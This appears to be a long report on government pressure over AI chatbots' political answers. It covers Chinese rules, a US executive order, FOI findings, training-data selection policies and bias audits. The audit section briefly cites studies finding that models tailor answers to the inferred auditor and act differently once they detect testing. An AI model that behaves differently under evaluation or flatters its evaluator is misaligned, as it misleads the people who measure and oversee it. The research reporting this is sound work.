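The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* sorts government influence into five kinds: binding rules, soft rules, investment, procurement (what governments buy), and informal influence. Each can affect the infrastructure behind a model, its development or its deployment. The initiative brings together companies, civil society groups, academics and investors. Google and Meta, which both receive government demands, belong to the working group that helped write the brief.

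Binding rules include laws and court orders. *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (Anzabi, 2026) describes how a Turkish court blocked access to Grok content in July 2025, after the chatbot gave answers that the authorities considered insulting to President Erdoğan. The stated reason was to protect public order. Such an order is at least visible, so lawyers can challenge it and users can find out why an answer disappeared.

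Soft rules are standards and guidelines without direct legal force. In February 2024, Google's Gemini told users that some experts had called the Indian prime minister's policies fascist. The Indian government accused Google of violating the country's IT rules and issued an advisory that told developers to get clearance before launching AI models. It dropped the clearance requirement within weeks, but by then developers knew which kind of answer had provoked the government. Anzabi adds that a binding Indian rule from early 2026 gives platforms three hours to remove unlawful AI-generated content once the government flags it. Platforms therefore have little time to decide whether the flagged content is unlawful.

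Governments can also influence a model's answers by funding it. The European Commission helped fund TildeOpen LLM, whose developers filtered out Russian state propaganda. There is no sign that the Commission asked for the filter, and public funding alone is weak evidence of pressure. An auditor would want to check whether the grant's terms mentioned political content and whether the developers feared losing later grants.

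Procurement gives a government influence as a customer, and the most important example is the American executive order discussed below.

Informal influence, such as private requests, public complaints and threats of investigation, leaves the least evidence. In 2025, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to AI companies because chatbots had ranked Donald Trump poorly among recent presidents on antisemitism. According to FIRE, an American free speech organisation, Bailey called one such answer "objectively" wrong and cited Trump's decision to move the US embassy in Israel to Jerusalem. He filed no lawsuit, but FIRE believes his threat put considerable pressure on the company to revise its answers. That is plausible, but it isn't evidence that the company did so. Bailey's letters were public, and a request made by telephone would be harder to detect.

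### The three-part test

International human rights law offers a way to judge a government's demand. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information. A government may restrict this freedom only if the restriction passes three tests, which the Global Network Initiative sets out using guidance from the UN Human Rights Committee.

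The first test is legality, which requires a public law to authorise the restriction in wording precise enough for people to know what it forbids. A ban on publishing a false polling date could pass, but a ban on "undermining confidence in elections" probably couldn't, because nobody can tell in advance whether it covers an accurate report of a counting error.

The government must also have a legitimate aim. The covenant allows only protecting the rights and reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals. Saving a minister from embarrassment does not qualify. But governments have considerable room to decide what threatens security or order, so an official can usually name an acceptable aim, which makes this the easiest of the three tests to pass on paper.

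Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. The government must identify a specific threat, show a direct and immediate connection between the expression and that threat, and choose the least intrusive measure that would work. If a correction beside a false claim would prevent the harm, the government shouldn't demand that developers remove all of the publisher's articles.

The last test is especially hard for demands about training text to pass. The initiative warns that if a government sets conditions on what goes into a model in order to restrict what comes out, the consequences are likely to be disproportionate and unintended. Limits on output can be narrower, and the initiative says they should focus on illegal content. It also notes that retraining a model is difficult, so a mistaken restriction on training text may be hard to undo.

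The covenant binds governments, not companies, and China has signed but never ratified it. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies have a separate responsibility to respect human rights, even where national law does not fully protect them. A developer can therefore use the test to decide how to respond to a demand, whether or not the government accepts it.

### China's rules for generative AI

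China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect in August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms the country's image or undermines national unity. They also prohibit content that most governments restrict in some form, such as the promotion of terrorism. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. According to the Global Network Initiative, developers must also file a security self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China before deployment.

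The government's stated purposes are to promote the healthy development of generative AI, safeguard national security and the public interest, and protect people's lawful rights. The measures also require developers to prevent discrimination, respect intellectual property and improve accuracy. A defender of the system could add that a popular chatbot can spread a false rumour to millions of people in a day, so it makes sense to test it before release. China now recommends its approach abroad. Anzabi notes that China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 invokes "public good" and "safety".

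In February 2024, the country's cybersecurity standards committee turned these duties into numbers in a document called *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*. The document is guidance in form, but developers use it to prepare the assessments they must file. A national standard on the same subject followed in 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, and sets these thresholds:

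| What the developer checks | Size of the check | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training text | Not fixed | No more than 5% illegal or harmful material |
| The training text, read by people | At least 4,000 random items | At least 96% acceptable |
| The training text, checked by keywords or classifiers | At least 10% of the text | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers to general test questions | At least 1,000, from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
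| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | At least 300, from a bank of at least 500 | No more than 5% refused |

A developer that draws 300 questions of each of the last two kinds must therefore show at least 285 refusals on the questions a model should refuse and no more than 15 on those it should not. The latter cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, so to pass, a model must give acceptable answers to many political questions rather than decline to discuss Chinese politics at all.

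This gives developers a reason to leave information out rather than refuse to answer. It could help explain why Wenxiaoyan's answers omit information and why DeepSeek-R1 gives stock pro-government statements, though neither study traced the behaviour to the standard.

The 5% limit applies to whole sources. If 6% of a newspaper's articles contain prohibited material, the developer is supposed to leave out the other 94% as well. Under the document, developers are also not supposed to train on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws, so foreign news sites that Chinese users can't open are off limits too.

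The sampling rules make the estimated pass rate precise, since a random sample of 4,000 items can estimate a rate of 96% to within about 0.6 percentage points. But two reviewers could still disagree about whether an accurate article on the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests harms the country's image, and a larger sample wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

China's rules on political knowledge fail the human rights test. They are public, which meets part of the legality requirement, but phrases such as "national image" are too vague for a developer to know what it may include. National security is a legitimate aim, but protecting a ruling party from peaceful criticism is not. The rules also don't require anyone to link a fact to a specific threat before removing that fact. Some provisions, such as those against inciting terrorism, could pass on their own, so the failure of the political restrictions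 doesn't make every Chinese safety rule censorship.

The Oversight Board found a pattern that fits these rules. All 60 of DeepSeek-V3's clear yes-or-no opinions about Chinese leaders and institutions were favourable. For DeepSeek-R1, 84% of 56 such answers were favourable, compared with 2% of its answers about Turkey. The Board used copies hosted mainly in the United States, so a filter on DeepSeek's service can't explain the result, but the training text or the company's choices could.

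### What the US government asks of vendors

In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under the first, truth-seeking, a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under the second, ideological neutrality, it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

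The government argues that Americans will increasingly learn from AI and need reliable answers from it. As an example, the order describes an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The government accepts that it should hesitate to regulate models in the private market, but says it has an obligation not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A vendor can meet this condition by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Under the order, the White House budget office must avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to hand over model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). A vendor that breaks the contract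 terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time may lose the contract and have to pay for removing the model.

In December 2025, the budget office issued memo M-26-04, which requires agencies to write the two principles into their contracts for language models. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the vendor's acceptable use policy, a document describing the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. Agencies that need more can ask about system prompts, content moderation, training after the initial stage, and tests for bias. Much of this would also help an outside auditor, but the documents a vendor gives an agency aren't necessarily public.

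### Buying a model and regulating one

A government that buys a product can reasonably specify what it wants. An agency that needs a chatbot to answer questions about pensions may insist on accurate and nonpartisan answers, just as it may from its own staff. A vendor can turn down the contract and keep selling the same model to everyone else. By contrast, the Federal Trade Commission's proposed policy on accuracy could affect models sold to the public, which is partly why The Future of Free Speech, Calvet-Bademunt's think tank, argues that it would violate the First Amendment.

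The distinction weakens if a vendor changes its only model to win a federal contract. A vendor can cheaply add a separate system prompt for government users without changing other users' answers. Training a separate model is expensive, so a vendor that meets the principles through data filtering or post-training may change what everyone gets. An auditor should therefore find out at which stage the vendor complied. If only the federal version has the new instructions, the government has bought a customised product, but if the vendor filtered the training text for all its models, a purchasing rule has influenced what the public can learn.

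American law similarly limits the conditions the government can attach to public funding. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court held that the government could decide what its money paid for, but could not require organisations fighting HIV/AIDS to adopt its views on prostitution as their own policy. The order doesn't openly demand anything about a vendor's other products. The legal question would be harder if officials threatened vendors with the loss of contracts to make them change those products.

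The order does better than China's rules under the human rights test. It is public, it pursues a reasonable aim for a buyer, and its disclosure option is less intrusive than a ban on particular answers. Its obvious weakness is that it doesn't define ideology clearly. The Global Network Initiative reports concerns that nobody has an objective way to define bias or show that a model has none. The order's only example of a dogma also comes from one side of American politics. To pass the reversal test, agencies would have to act just as firmly against a model that favoured the president's own party. Their decisions on complaints about bias in either direction would be better evidence of neutrality than the text of the order.

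China's rules are harder for developers to avoid than the American order. They cover every public service in the mainland market, and a developer can't escape the political restrictions by disclosing its choices. A vendor that won't comply with the American order loses the government as a customer, which may be a very large loss.

### What sixteen agencies disclosed

Both governments published their rules, so anyone can read and criticise them, but private contacts are harder to scrutinise. In 2026, the Oversight Board sent freedom of information requests to 16 government agencies in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the UK. Asare-Kyei (2026), a member of the Board, reports the results in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change*.

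The Board asked whether each agency had contacted AI companies to obtain users' prompts or the models' responses. It also asked whether the agencies had requested that models produce or withhold specific information, or promote or avoid particular opinions or factual claims. It requested the legal basis for any such contacts, with data and examples. The Board chose the countries partly because social media companies had reported many government requests there, and it assumed those governments might also approach AI companies.

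None of the agencies supplied the information. Twelve said they did not have it or had no relevant policy: all six in Brazil, the one in Germany, three of the four in India, and Ofcom and the Home Office in the UK. South Africa's communications department sent no formal response. The UK's technology department said answering would cost too much, and did not reply after the Board narrowed its request. London's Metropolitan Police said it had no relevant policy but would neither confirm nor deny holding the other information. India's Election Commission refused the request, citing trade secrets and commercial confidence, and refused again on appeal.

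The twelve denials rule out very little. Freedom of information laws generally cover recorded information, so requests would not uncover a phone call that nobody wrote down. The reply from India's IT ministry is also hard to reconcile with the public record, because the ministry had issued the 2024 advisory after Gemini's answer about the prime minister. It may have read the Board's questions narrowly. The Election Commission's answer is the most puzzling, since it is unclear what trade secret would be at stake if it had never contacted an AI company. But officials sometimes cite an exemption without checking whether they hold any relevant records, so the refusal doesn't prove that there was any contact.

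### What the companies publish

Companies could fill this gap, but so far they disclose little about requests to change answers. Asare-Kyei notes that OpenAI and Anthropic publish how many government requests they receive for users' prompts and the models' responses, how many they comply with, and how many accounts are affected. OpenAI also publishes a policy on government requests to remove or restrict content. The company considers human rights when reviewing these requests and says it may tell users about a request unless the law forbids it.

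The published numbers are mostly about privacy. That matters for politics too, because people may avoid sensitive questions if they think the police could read them. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes an American case in which investigators used specific ChatGPT prompts to try to identify an unknown user. The case concerned child safety and the request was narrow, but another government could use the same method to find whoever asked about a banned protest. An auditor can't tell from any of this whether an official asked for different answers.

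To check for government pressure, an auditor would need to know which governments asked for changes, what they wanted, which law they cited, and whether the company changed its training text, post-training, system prompt or filters as a result. The reports contain almost nothing about what governments and the companies discussed. A count of formal legal requests would also leave out a minister's call or a remark during contract talks.

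The Oversight Board has asked Meta to count government requests that cite national law separately from those that cite Meta's content rules. An official who has no law to rely on can report a post under the company's rules and let the company remove it as an ordinary violation. Similarly, an official could tell an AI developer that a newspaper fails the developer's quality standard. The developer's records would then show a quality decision, even though a government had prompted it.

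### What the Oversight Board recommends

The Oversight Board found that models refused requests critical of restrictive governments more often than requests critical of permissive ones. It then recommended that developers disclose and explain how they respond to government requests at every stage, from training to updates after release, and publish a policy for demands that conflict with international human rights law. When a legal restriction, company policy, formal request or informal pressure affects an answer, the Board wants the user to get a notice that identifies the restriction and the country behind it.

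Developers should also look for effects of restrictive laws that their models have picked up unintentionally, and correct them. Finally, they should tell the businesses and governments that build products on their models what approach they took, for example in the technical document that accompanies a release.

Meta's experience suggests that notices are practical in some cases. After an earlier recommendation from the Board, Meta began telling users when it had removed their posts because of a government request. An AI developer could give a similar notice when an output filter blocks an answer, since the filter's designers know which rule it applies. Notices are much harder to provide when the developer filters training data. If a model never learned about a court ruling, no answer is blocked, so nothing in the conversation would trigger a notice. The developer has to disclose the request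 outside the conversation.

The Board's recommendations also depend on companies reporting pressure from governments that can punish them for reporting it. Some laws forbid disclosure, and a developer may fear losing access to a market even where disclosure is legal. The recommendations would still make hiding pressure riskier, because a company that had promised to report informal pressure would have to break its own policy to hide it.

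### If a minister telephoned first

Suppose a minister called the hypothetical developer's chief executive a week before anyone proposed the lower weight, and sent nothing in writing. His party won the disputed election, and the news group supports the party that lost. He complained that the group's election articles were "poisoning" the model and mentioned that his department would soon choose a supplier for a large AI contract.

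The call fails the human rights test. No public law authorised the request, and nobody outside the conversation could challenge it. Preventing harm from invented vote counts might be a legitimate aim, but protecting the minister's party from criticism is not, and he didn't say which articles he meant. The measure is also far too broad, since most of the group's election articles are sound. The developer could instead remove only the fabrications, or add the certified results and court rulings.

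Officials can contact a developer without pressuring it. For example, an election office might tell a developer that its model gives the wrong closing time for polling stations and point to the published schedule. Anyone can check that claim. A call looks more like pressure when a minister offers no evidence, has a personal interest in the outcome, and reminds the developer of what it could lose.

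However, the developer shouldn't keep the fabricated stories merely because a minister complained. If it did, a politician could protect false stories by demanding their removal. As in Brennan's test, the developer needs to find out whether it would have made the change without the call. The dates and scope of its first checks for fabrications should help to show this.

The Global Network Initiative advises companies to ensure that they and the government both document a demand, to interpret it narrowly, and to challenge it if it is disproportionate. It also recommends deciding in advance how to respond to unwritten requests from officials. The hypothetical developer should therefore write down what the minister said, ask him for a written request that cites a law, and tell its board about the call and the possible contract. It should suspend the lower weight in the meantime. People who aren't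 involved in the contract bid and don't know about the call could then check articles from every outlet with the publishers' names removed.

If their results support a rule that applies to all the outlets, the developer can adopt it but should disclose the minister's call along with the rule. Users may reasonably trust the change less once they know about the call. If the developer keeps the call secret, users can't make that judgment, and the minister will have reason to think another private call might work.

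## Writing the policy before the change

The hypothetical developer began looking for a fair rule after someone had already chosen a target. That is hard even for an honest developer, because it knows which outlet the rule will affect and may choose a threshold that catches only the news group, perhaps without noticing. If it had written the rule a year earlier, before checking anyone's articles, it could not have fitted the rule to the group. The chief executive could also have cited the rule when the minister telephoned.

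The American Library Association's *Why Do I Need a Policy?* recommends that every library have a comprehensive written policy for selecting, weeding and reconsidering material. The governing board should approve the policy, all staff should know it, and the library should distribute it widely and revise it regularly.

### What goes into a selection policy

A policy usually starts by stating the collection's purpose. A school library may exist to support the curriculum, and a town library to serve everyone in the town. Without an agreed purpose, almost any reason for leaving a book out can seem relevant. A developer might write that its training text should let the model give an accurate account of elections, including the main disputes about them. Staff could not then justify cutting a source on the grounds that it embarrasses the company.

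The policy also assigns responsibility for choosing, normally to the director and professional staff, which makes interference easier to recognise. When the Island Trees school board ordered books off the shelves, it bypassed the people whose job was to judge them. A developer could give the decision to its head of training data and exclude anyone who negotiates government contracts from making it.

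Criteria come next. According to the association's guidance on *Selection Criteria*, they let librarians make informed choices. Common criteria are accuracy, relevance to readers, reviews, cost and how well an item fits the rest of the collection. Librarians still have to use judgment, but written criteria let an outsider compare two decisions and ask why similar books were treated differently.

Many library policies have a section on controversial material, which commits the library to judging it by the same criteria as everything else. This section is meant to prevent the quiet avoidance that Fiske found among Californian librarians. The equivalent for a developer is a sentence stating that controversy alone is never a reason to give a source less weight.

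Removal needs its own criteria, and a developer's have to cover reduced weights and post-training as well as deletion. Otherwise, staff who are not allowed to delete an article could halve its weight five times, leaving it with about 3% of its original influence.

Reviewing a library's policy on a fixed schedule keeps it current and makes a revision in the middle of a dispute stand out. School libraries often separate policies, which the board approves and publishes, from procedures, which administrators can change more easily and may not publish. A developer could sensibly leave software settings to procedures. But the share of fabricated articles that triggers a penalty belongs in the policy, since anyone who can change that number can choose which outlets are penalized.

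When a governing body approves the rules, someone other than the selectors answers for them, and staff can more easily refuse a powerful person's request. However, the boards in Island Trees and Llano County contributed to the problem. Having a board approve general rules in advance is safer than having it decide on individual titles, because the board doesn't yet know whom the rules will hurt.

The case for a written policy applies to private developers as well as public bodies. The American Library Association's *Selection Policies for Non-Public Institutions* gives private institutions separate guidance, but it also starts by recommending that every library have a written policy. A private library can bind itself by publishing rules that its users can hold it to.

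### The Library Bill of Rights

Many libraries attach the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights* (1939) to their own policies. It is a statement of principles, not a law, and the association has amended it several times, most recently in 2019. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, a private institution, reproduces it with its library's collection policy.

Under Article I, libraries should not exclude materials "because of the origin, background, or views" of the people who created them. A rule that lowers the weight of the news group's articles because the group supports a party would violate this standard, but a rule about invented facts would not, as long as the developer applies it to every outlet.

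Under Article II, libraries should provide "all points of view on current and historical issues" and not remove materials "because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval." A library with limited shelves can't literally provide all points of view. The article also doesn't settle whether an invented vote count is part of a point of view. The sensible reading is that the losing party's case against the result is a point of view but the invented count is not, so a developer can drop the count but must keep the case.

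Under Article III, libraries should challenge censorship as part of their duty to inform people, which goes further than not censoring anything themselves. A developer that accepted the same duty would contest a minister's demand and might also correct gaps its model had inherited from censored websites.

### Treating training text as a collection

In *Lessons from Archives* (2019), Jo and Gebru proposed bringing such practices into machine learning. They described archives as the product of long debate about what to collect and how, and looked at how archivists had dealt with consent, power, inclusivity, transparency, ethics and privacy. They urged developers to be more "interventionist", which means deciding what a collection should contain and then finding it, instead of taking whatever text is easiest to get.

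They also wanted a new field of research for gathering, annotating and documenting data, with its own ethical oversight. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020) highlights their proposal that institutions form consortia to share data and costs, as libraries and archives do. A consortium could help a small developer that can't afford to license newspapers from across the political spectrum.

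Desai, Pasquetto and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *An archival perspective on pretraining data* that other developers reuse training collections and build on them, and that each reuse makes a collection seem more legitimate. If the hypothetical developer released its reweighted text, another company could adopt the lower weight on the news group's articles without considering the reasons for it. In an earlier version of the work, Desai, Jacobs and Card (2023) described choices about what to include as "necessarily subjective decisions about values". That subjectivity is a good reason to write the values down, though it doesn't make every choice equally defensible.

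Developers have taken up parts of this programme. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) released eight terabytes of text collected from 30 sources, including research papers, books, encyclopedias and code. The selection standard was clear, since all the text had to be in the public domain or openly licensed, and anyone can inspect the result. But a clear standard can still have political side effects. Works by the US federal government are generally in the public domain, while most newspaper articles are under copyright, so such a collection may contain more official accounts of an event than independent reporting on it.

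The closed commercial models have changed less. Their developers publish long documents about how a model should answer but very little about how they choose its training text.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have settled

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), the most detailed of these documents, forbids the model to steer users towards an agenda of its own. It counts concealing relevant facts, omitting certain viewpoints and refusing to engage with controversial topics as possible forms of steering. By default, the model should take an objective point of view, present the strongest arguments for each significant position, and give each position attention according to how accepted it is and the evidence for it. The model should avoid false neutrality where no valid opposing view exists.

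One of OpenAI's examples concerns Tiananmen Square. A good answer describes the 1989 protests and massacre and mentions that China still censors discussion of them. In one of the two bad answers, the model declines to discuss the subject. In the other, it cheerfully describes the square as a landmark without mentioning the protests. The policy therefore covers both refusal and omission, but many tests of political censorship don't cover both.

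The rules have different levels of authority. The objective point of view is a default that users and developers can override only by explicit instruction, while the rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline, which context alone can override. OpenAI promises that localisation of its own products will never override principles above the guideline level, except to comply with the law. That promise covers objectivity but not the rule about topics, although the ban on steering may protect that rule. OpenAI also promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws.

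Companies that build on OpenAI's models have more freedom. For example, they are allowed to instruct the model to argue against affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know about the instruction.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, organising it around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on a guess that the user would like it.

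Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the public commitments unchanged and the order of authority much the same. He mainly criticized the new examples, because many have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness in any policy on politics, because people rarely need help with the easy cases.

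Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its Claude models, relies less on rules. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action. On politics, however, the two documents describe similar behaviour. Anthropic wants Claude to be fair to people across political divides, much as a judge or civil servant should be. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself. Where the evidence is clear, it should state the facts plainly, even if some people won't welcome them. It should avoid deliberate vagueness but may openly decline to answer.

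Neither document contains a rule for choosing political training text. They don't specify how much weight a partisan newspaper should get, how the company decides that a source is unreliable, or who approves a reduction. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation" and not a full account of how the company trains its models.

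OpenAI has promised never to use system messages in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. A developer could keep a promise worded like that and still give one party's newspapers less weight in the training text, because the promise covers only system messages. If the model then left a court ruling out of an answer, the answer would fall short of the behaviour OpenAI describes, but outsiders could not tell which of the developer's decisions caused the omission.

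OpenAI's approval process also differs from a library's. Anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. Involving so many people makes it harder for one person to slip in a political rule. But they are all employees, and the company does not describe any approval by a governing board.

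### Testing whether a model follows its policy

A published policy gives auditors something definite to test. *SpecEval* (2025) took more than 100 statements from developers' behavioural rules, generated prompts to test each one, and gave the prompts to 16 models from six developers. Models from the same developers then judged whether the answers complied. The study found inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20%.

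Using a developer's own model as the judge is a fair minimum standard, since a company's models should at least satisfy its own rules when its own model applies them. But this works badly for omissions. If the judge and the tested model were trained on the same filtered text, they may both lack information about a court ruling that was filtered out. An auditor would need to give the judge a list of facts from an outside source.

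OpenAI released its own test, Model Spec Evals, in March 2026. It is designed to cover as many of the document's rules as possible with a small number of examples, and OpenAI reports that compliance has improved over time. A test this broad can show that a model doesn't follow a rule at all, but it has too few questions on each rule to detect a small difference in how the model treats the parties.

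A failure doesn't always mean that a company has broken its word. OpenAI writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, and training can have unintended effects, so the auditor should repeat the test on a later version. If a political failure persists for a year, delay is no longer a good explanation.

### Measuring political balance

Both companies have also built tests for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI described one with about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five wordings each, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A model graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors. It also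 estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

The second figure sounds tiny partly because most conversations aren't about politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 1% of the political ones. It would also mean 100,000 biased answers in every billion. *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, a news article on the test, criticizes OpenAI for never defining "bias" and for measuring how ChatGPT behaves more than whether it seeks the truth. The five faults do amount to a working definition, but the second criticism is right, because an answer could avoid all five and still give the wrong election result.

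Anthropic published a different design in November 2025. It wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for the same task from opposing political sides, such as an essay for Democratic health policy and one for Republican health policy. A Claude model checked whether the two answers were equally thorough and engaged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed in 94% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. Newer models have since replaced these, so the figures illustrate the method better than they rank current models.

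Paired requests are good at exposing a double standard. But two equally empty answers also count as even-handed, so a model that knows almost nothing about the disputed election might do well on this test.

Outside tests have given less favorable results. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which many models showed clear leanings. ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. The instructions in such a test can affect the results, because a model limited to one or two sentences may have no room for a second view.

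Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) argue in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* that models partly adapt their answers to the kind of person they infer is testing them. Fixed questionnaires typically place leading models on the left, but this may be partly because the models adapt to what they infer about researchers who use questionnaires. An auditor can check for this by asking the same questions while posing as a conservative, while posing as a liberal, and without stating any identity.

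Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, found another kind of bias that a questionnaire would miss. Models gave an argument less credit when it was attributed to someone expected to oppose it. This effect collapsed when the models detected systematic testing, which suggests that some tests should look like ordinary conversations. Loi wants developers to adopt explicit rules, open to challenge, on how models weigh evidence.

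No single measure seems good enough, so *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025) combines four into one index. These include standard political questionnaires and a comparison of models' wording with that of Republican and Democratic legislators. A combined index depends less on the quirks of one test. But if every component measures political leaning, the index still doesn't show whether the model is accurate.

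### Leaning one way and getting the facts wrong

David Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock separate two things that these tests tend to mix up. A model's viewpoint preference is its tendency to favour one political side. Its epistemic integrity is how well it follows the evidence, whichever side the evidence helps. The project proposal *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems* argues that developers and policymakers need clear measures of both.

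Forecasts are a promising way to measure the second, because events eventually show who was right. An auditor could ask a model for the probability of 200 political events, half of which would please each party, and calculate for each half:

tilt = average forecast − share of events that happened

Suppose that, for each party, half the events that would please it happen. If the model's forecasts average 60% for the first party's events and 45% for the second's, the tilts are +10 and −5 percentage points. The model has overrated the first party's prospects by 15 points relative to the second's, even if it never expressed an opinion. Another model might use warmer language about the first party and still forecast equally well for both.

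The distinction also explains why popularity is an incomplete test. Jewish World Review described a study in which 10,000 Americans judged whether AI answers were slanted. They preferred neutral answers, even over answers that matched their own party's views. That is encouraging for developers who want to be fair, but an answer can seem neutral and still leave out a court ruling.

A policy for the disputed election should therefore set two separate standards. The model would have to state the certified result and the main rulings correctly, and describe each party's case in terms its supporters would recognise. If the developer averaged the two into a single score, polite wording could make up for a missing fact.

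### A specimen clause

The simplest policy for the hypothetical developer might read: "The company may reduce the weight of unreliable or low-quality sources to help its models give accurate and balanced answers about elections." Few people would object to this, which is the problem. The sentence doesn't define "unreliable", limit the reduction or require the company to check anyone else. A more useful clause could read as follows:

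1. The company reduces the weight of election articles only to keep invented facts out of its models. A source's party, owner or opinions are never a reason, and neither is embarrassment to a candidate, an official or the company.
2. Before each training run, two reviewers with opposing political views read 400 randomly chosen election articles from every news outlet that has at least 1,000 in the training text. They do not see the outlet's name.
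3. An article counts as fabricated if both reviewers find that it presents an invented event, quotation, document or figure as real. Opinions, corrected mistakes and accurate reports of other people's false claims do not count.
4. The company removes every fabricated article it finds. If the sample contains 20 or more, the company also halves the weight of the outlet's unread election articles until reviewers have read them.
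5. The head of training data applies this clause, and nobody who deals with governments or sells to them takes part. Only the board can change the clause, and a change takes effect from the next training run.

| Situation | The vague sentence | The specimen clause |
|---|---|---|
| The news group fabricated 5% of its election articles | Allows any reduction, or none | Requires removal of the fabrications found, and perhaps a temporary reduction |
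| An outlet on the other side fabricated 7% | Lets the company ignore it | Requires the same check and the same consequences |
| An outlet accurately reports a losing candidate's false claims | Lets staff call the outlet unreliable | Gives no reason for a reduction |
| A minister complains about one outlet | Lets staff treat the complaint as evidence | Leaves the check unchanged |
| An executive wants a lower threshold after seeing the results | Sets no threshold to change | Requires the board's approval and a wait until the next training run |

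Whether an outlet reaches the threshold depends partly on which articles are sampled. An outlet that fabricated 3% of its articles would have about a 2% chance of reaching 20 fabrications in a sample of 400, and one that fabricated 8% would have about a 99% chance. The news group fabricated 300 of its 6,000 articles, which is 5%, the same rate as the threshold, so it has about a 53% chance. A developer that already knew the group's record could change the group's result by moving the threshold slightly, so the board should set the number before anyone has seen the samples.

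The temporary reduction also limits the harm of an unlucky sample. At two minutes each, one reviewer could read all 6,000 articles in about 200 hours, though checking the doubtful ones would take longer. If both reviewers finished before training began, the developer might not need the reduction at all. It could delete the fabrications they found and keep the sound articles at full weight.

The developer should try the clause on old articles before the board approves it. OpenAI applies a helpful standard to its own rules: two readers should be able to recognise whether an answer is clearly inside or outside them. Simple agreement can be misleading here, because most articles are sound. Suppose each reviewer marks 20 of 200 articles as fabricated, and they agree on 180 of the 200 overall. That is 90% agreement, but they have both marked only 10 of the same articles. A statistic called Cohen's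 kappa allows for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two reviewers who each marked 10% of articles at random would agree on 0.1² + 0.9², or 82%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. With that result, the developer should find out which articles the reviewers disagreed on and rewrite the definition of fabrication before using it.

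The clause still leaves small outlets unchecked, because reading 400 articles from each of 50 large ones would already take each reviewer about 670 hours. It also covers only the training text, so a developer could follow it exactly and then use post-training to make the model avoid discussing the election. The policy would need another clause covering the model's answers.

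## Recording and disclosing changes

Users can read a developer's published policy to learn what it has promised, but to judge a particular change they need to know what the developer did. A change record is a dated entry with this information. Most users will never open it, but it is still worth publishing because a journalist, a competitor or the news group itself can check it and tell others about any problems.

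### What the record should contain

The record should begin with what the developer changed and by how much. "We improved our election data" could mean anything from removing duplicate articles to removing everything from one newspaper. The record should also state the stage at which the developer made the change, since this determines how easily it can be undone and whom it affects. A developer can remove a line from one app's system prompt in minutes, while a change to the training text affects every product that uses the model.

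Readers also need to know who approved the change and who first asked for it, since these may be different people. If a minister telephoned to ask for a change and the head of training data approved it, a record that named only the head of training data would hide the minister's involvement. A job title is enough for staff, because publishing an engineer's name could expose them to abuse, but the record should name any official who makes a request in a public role.

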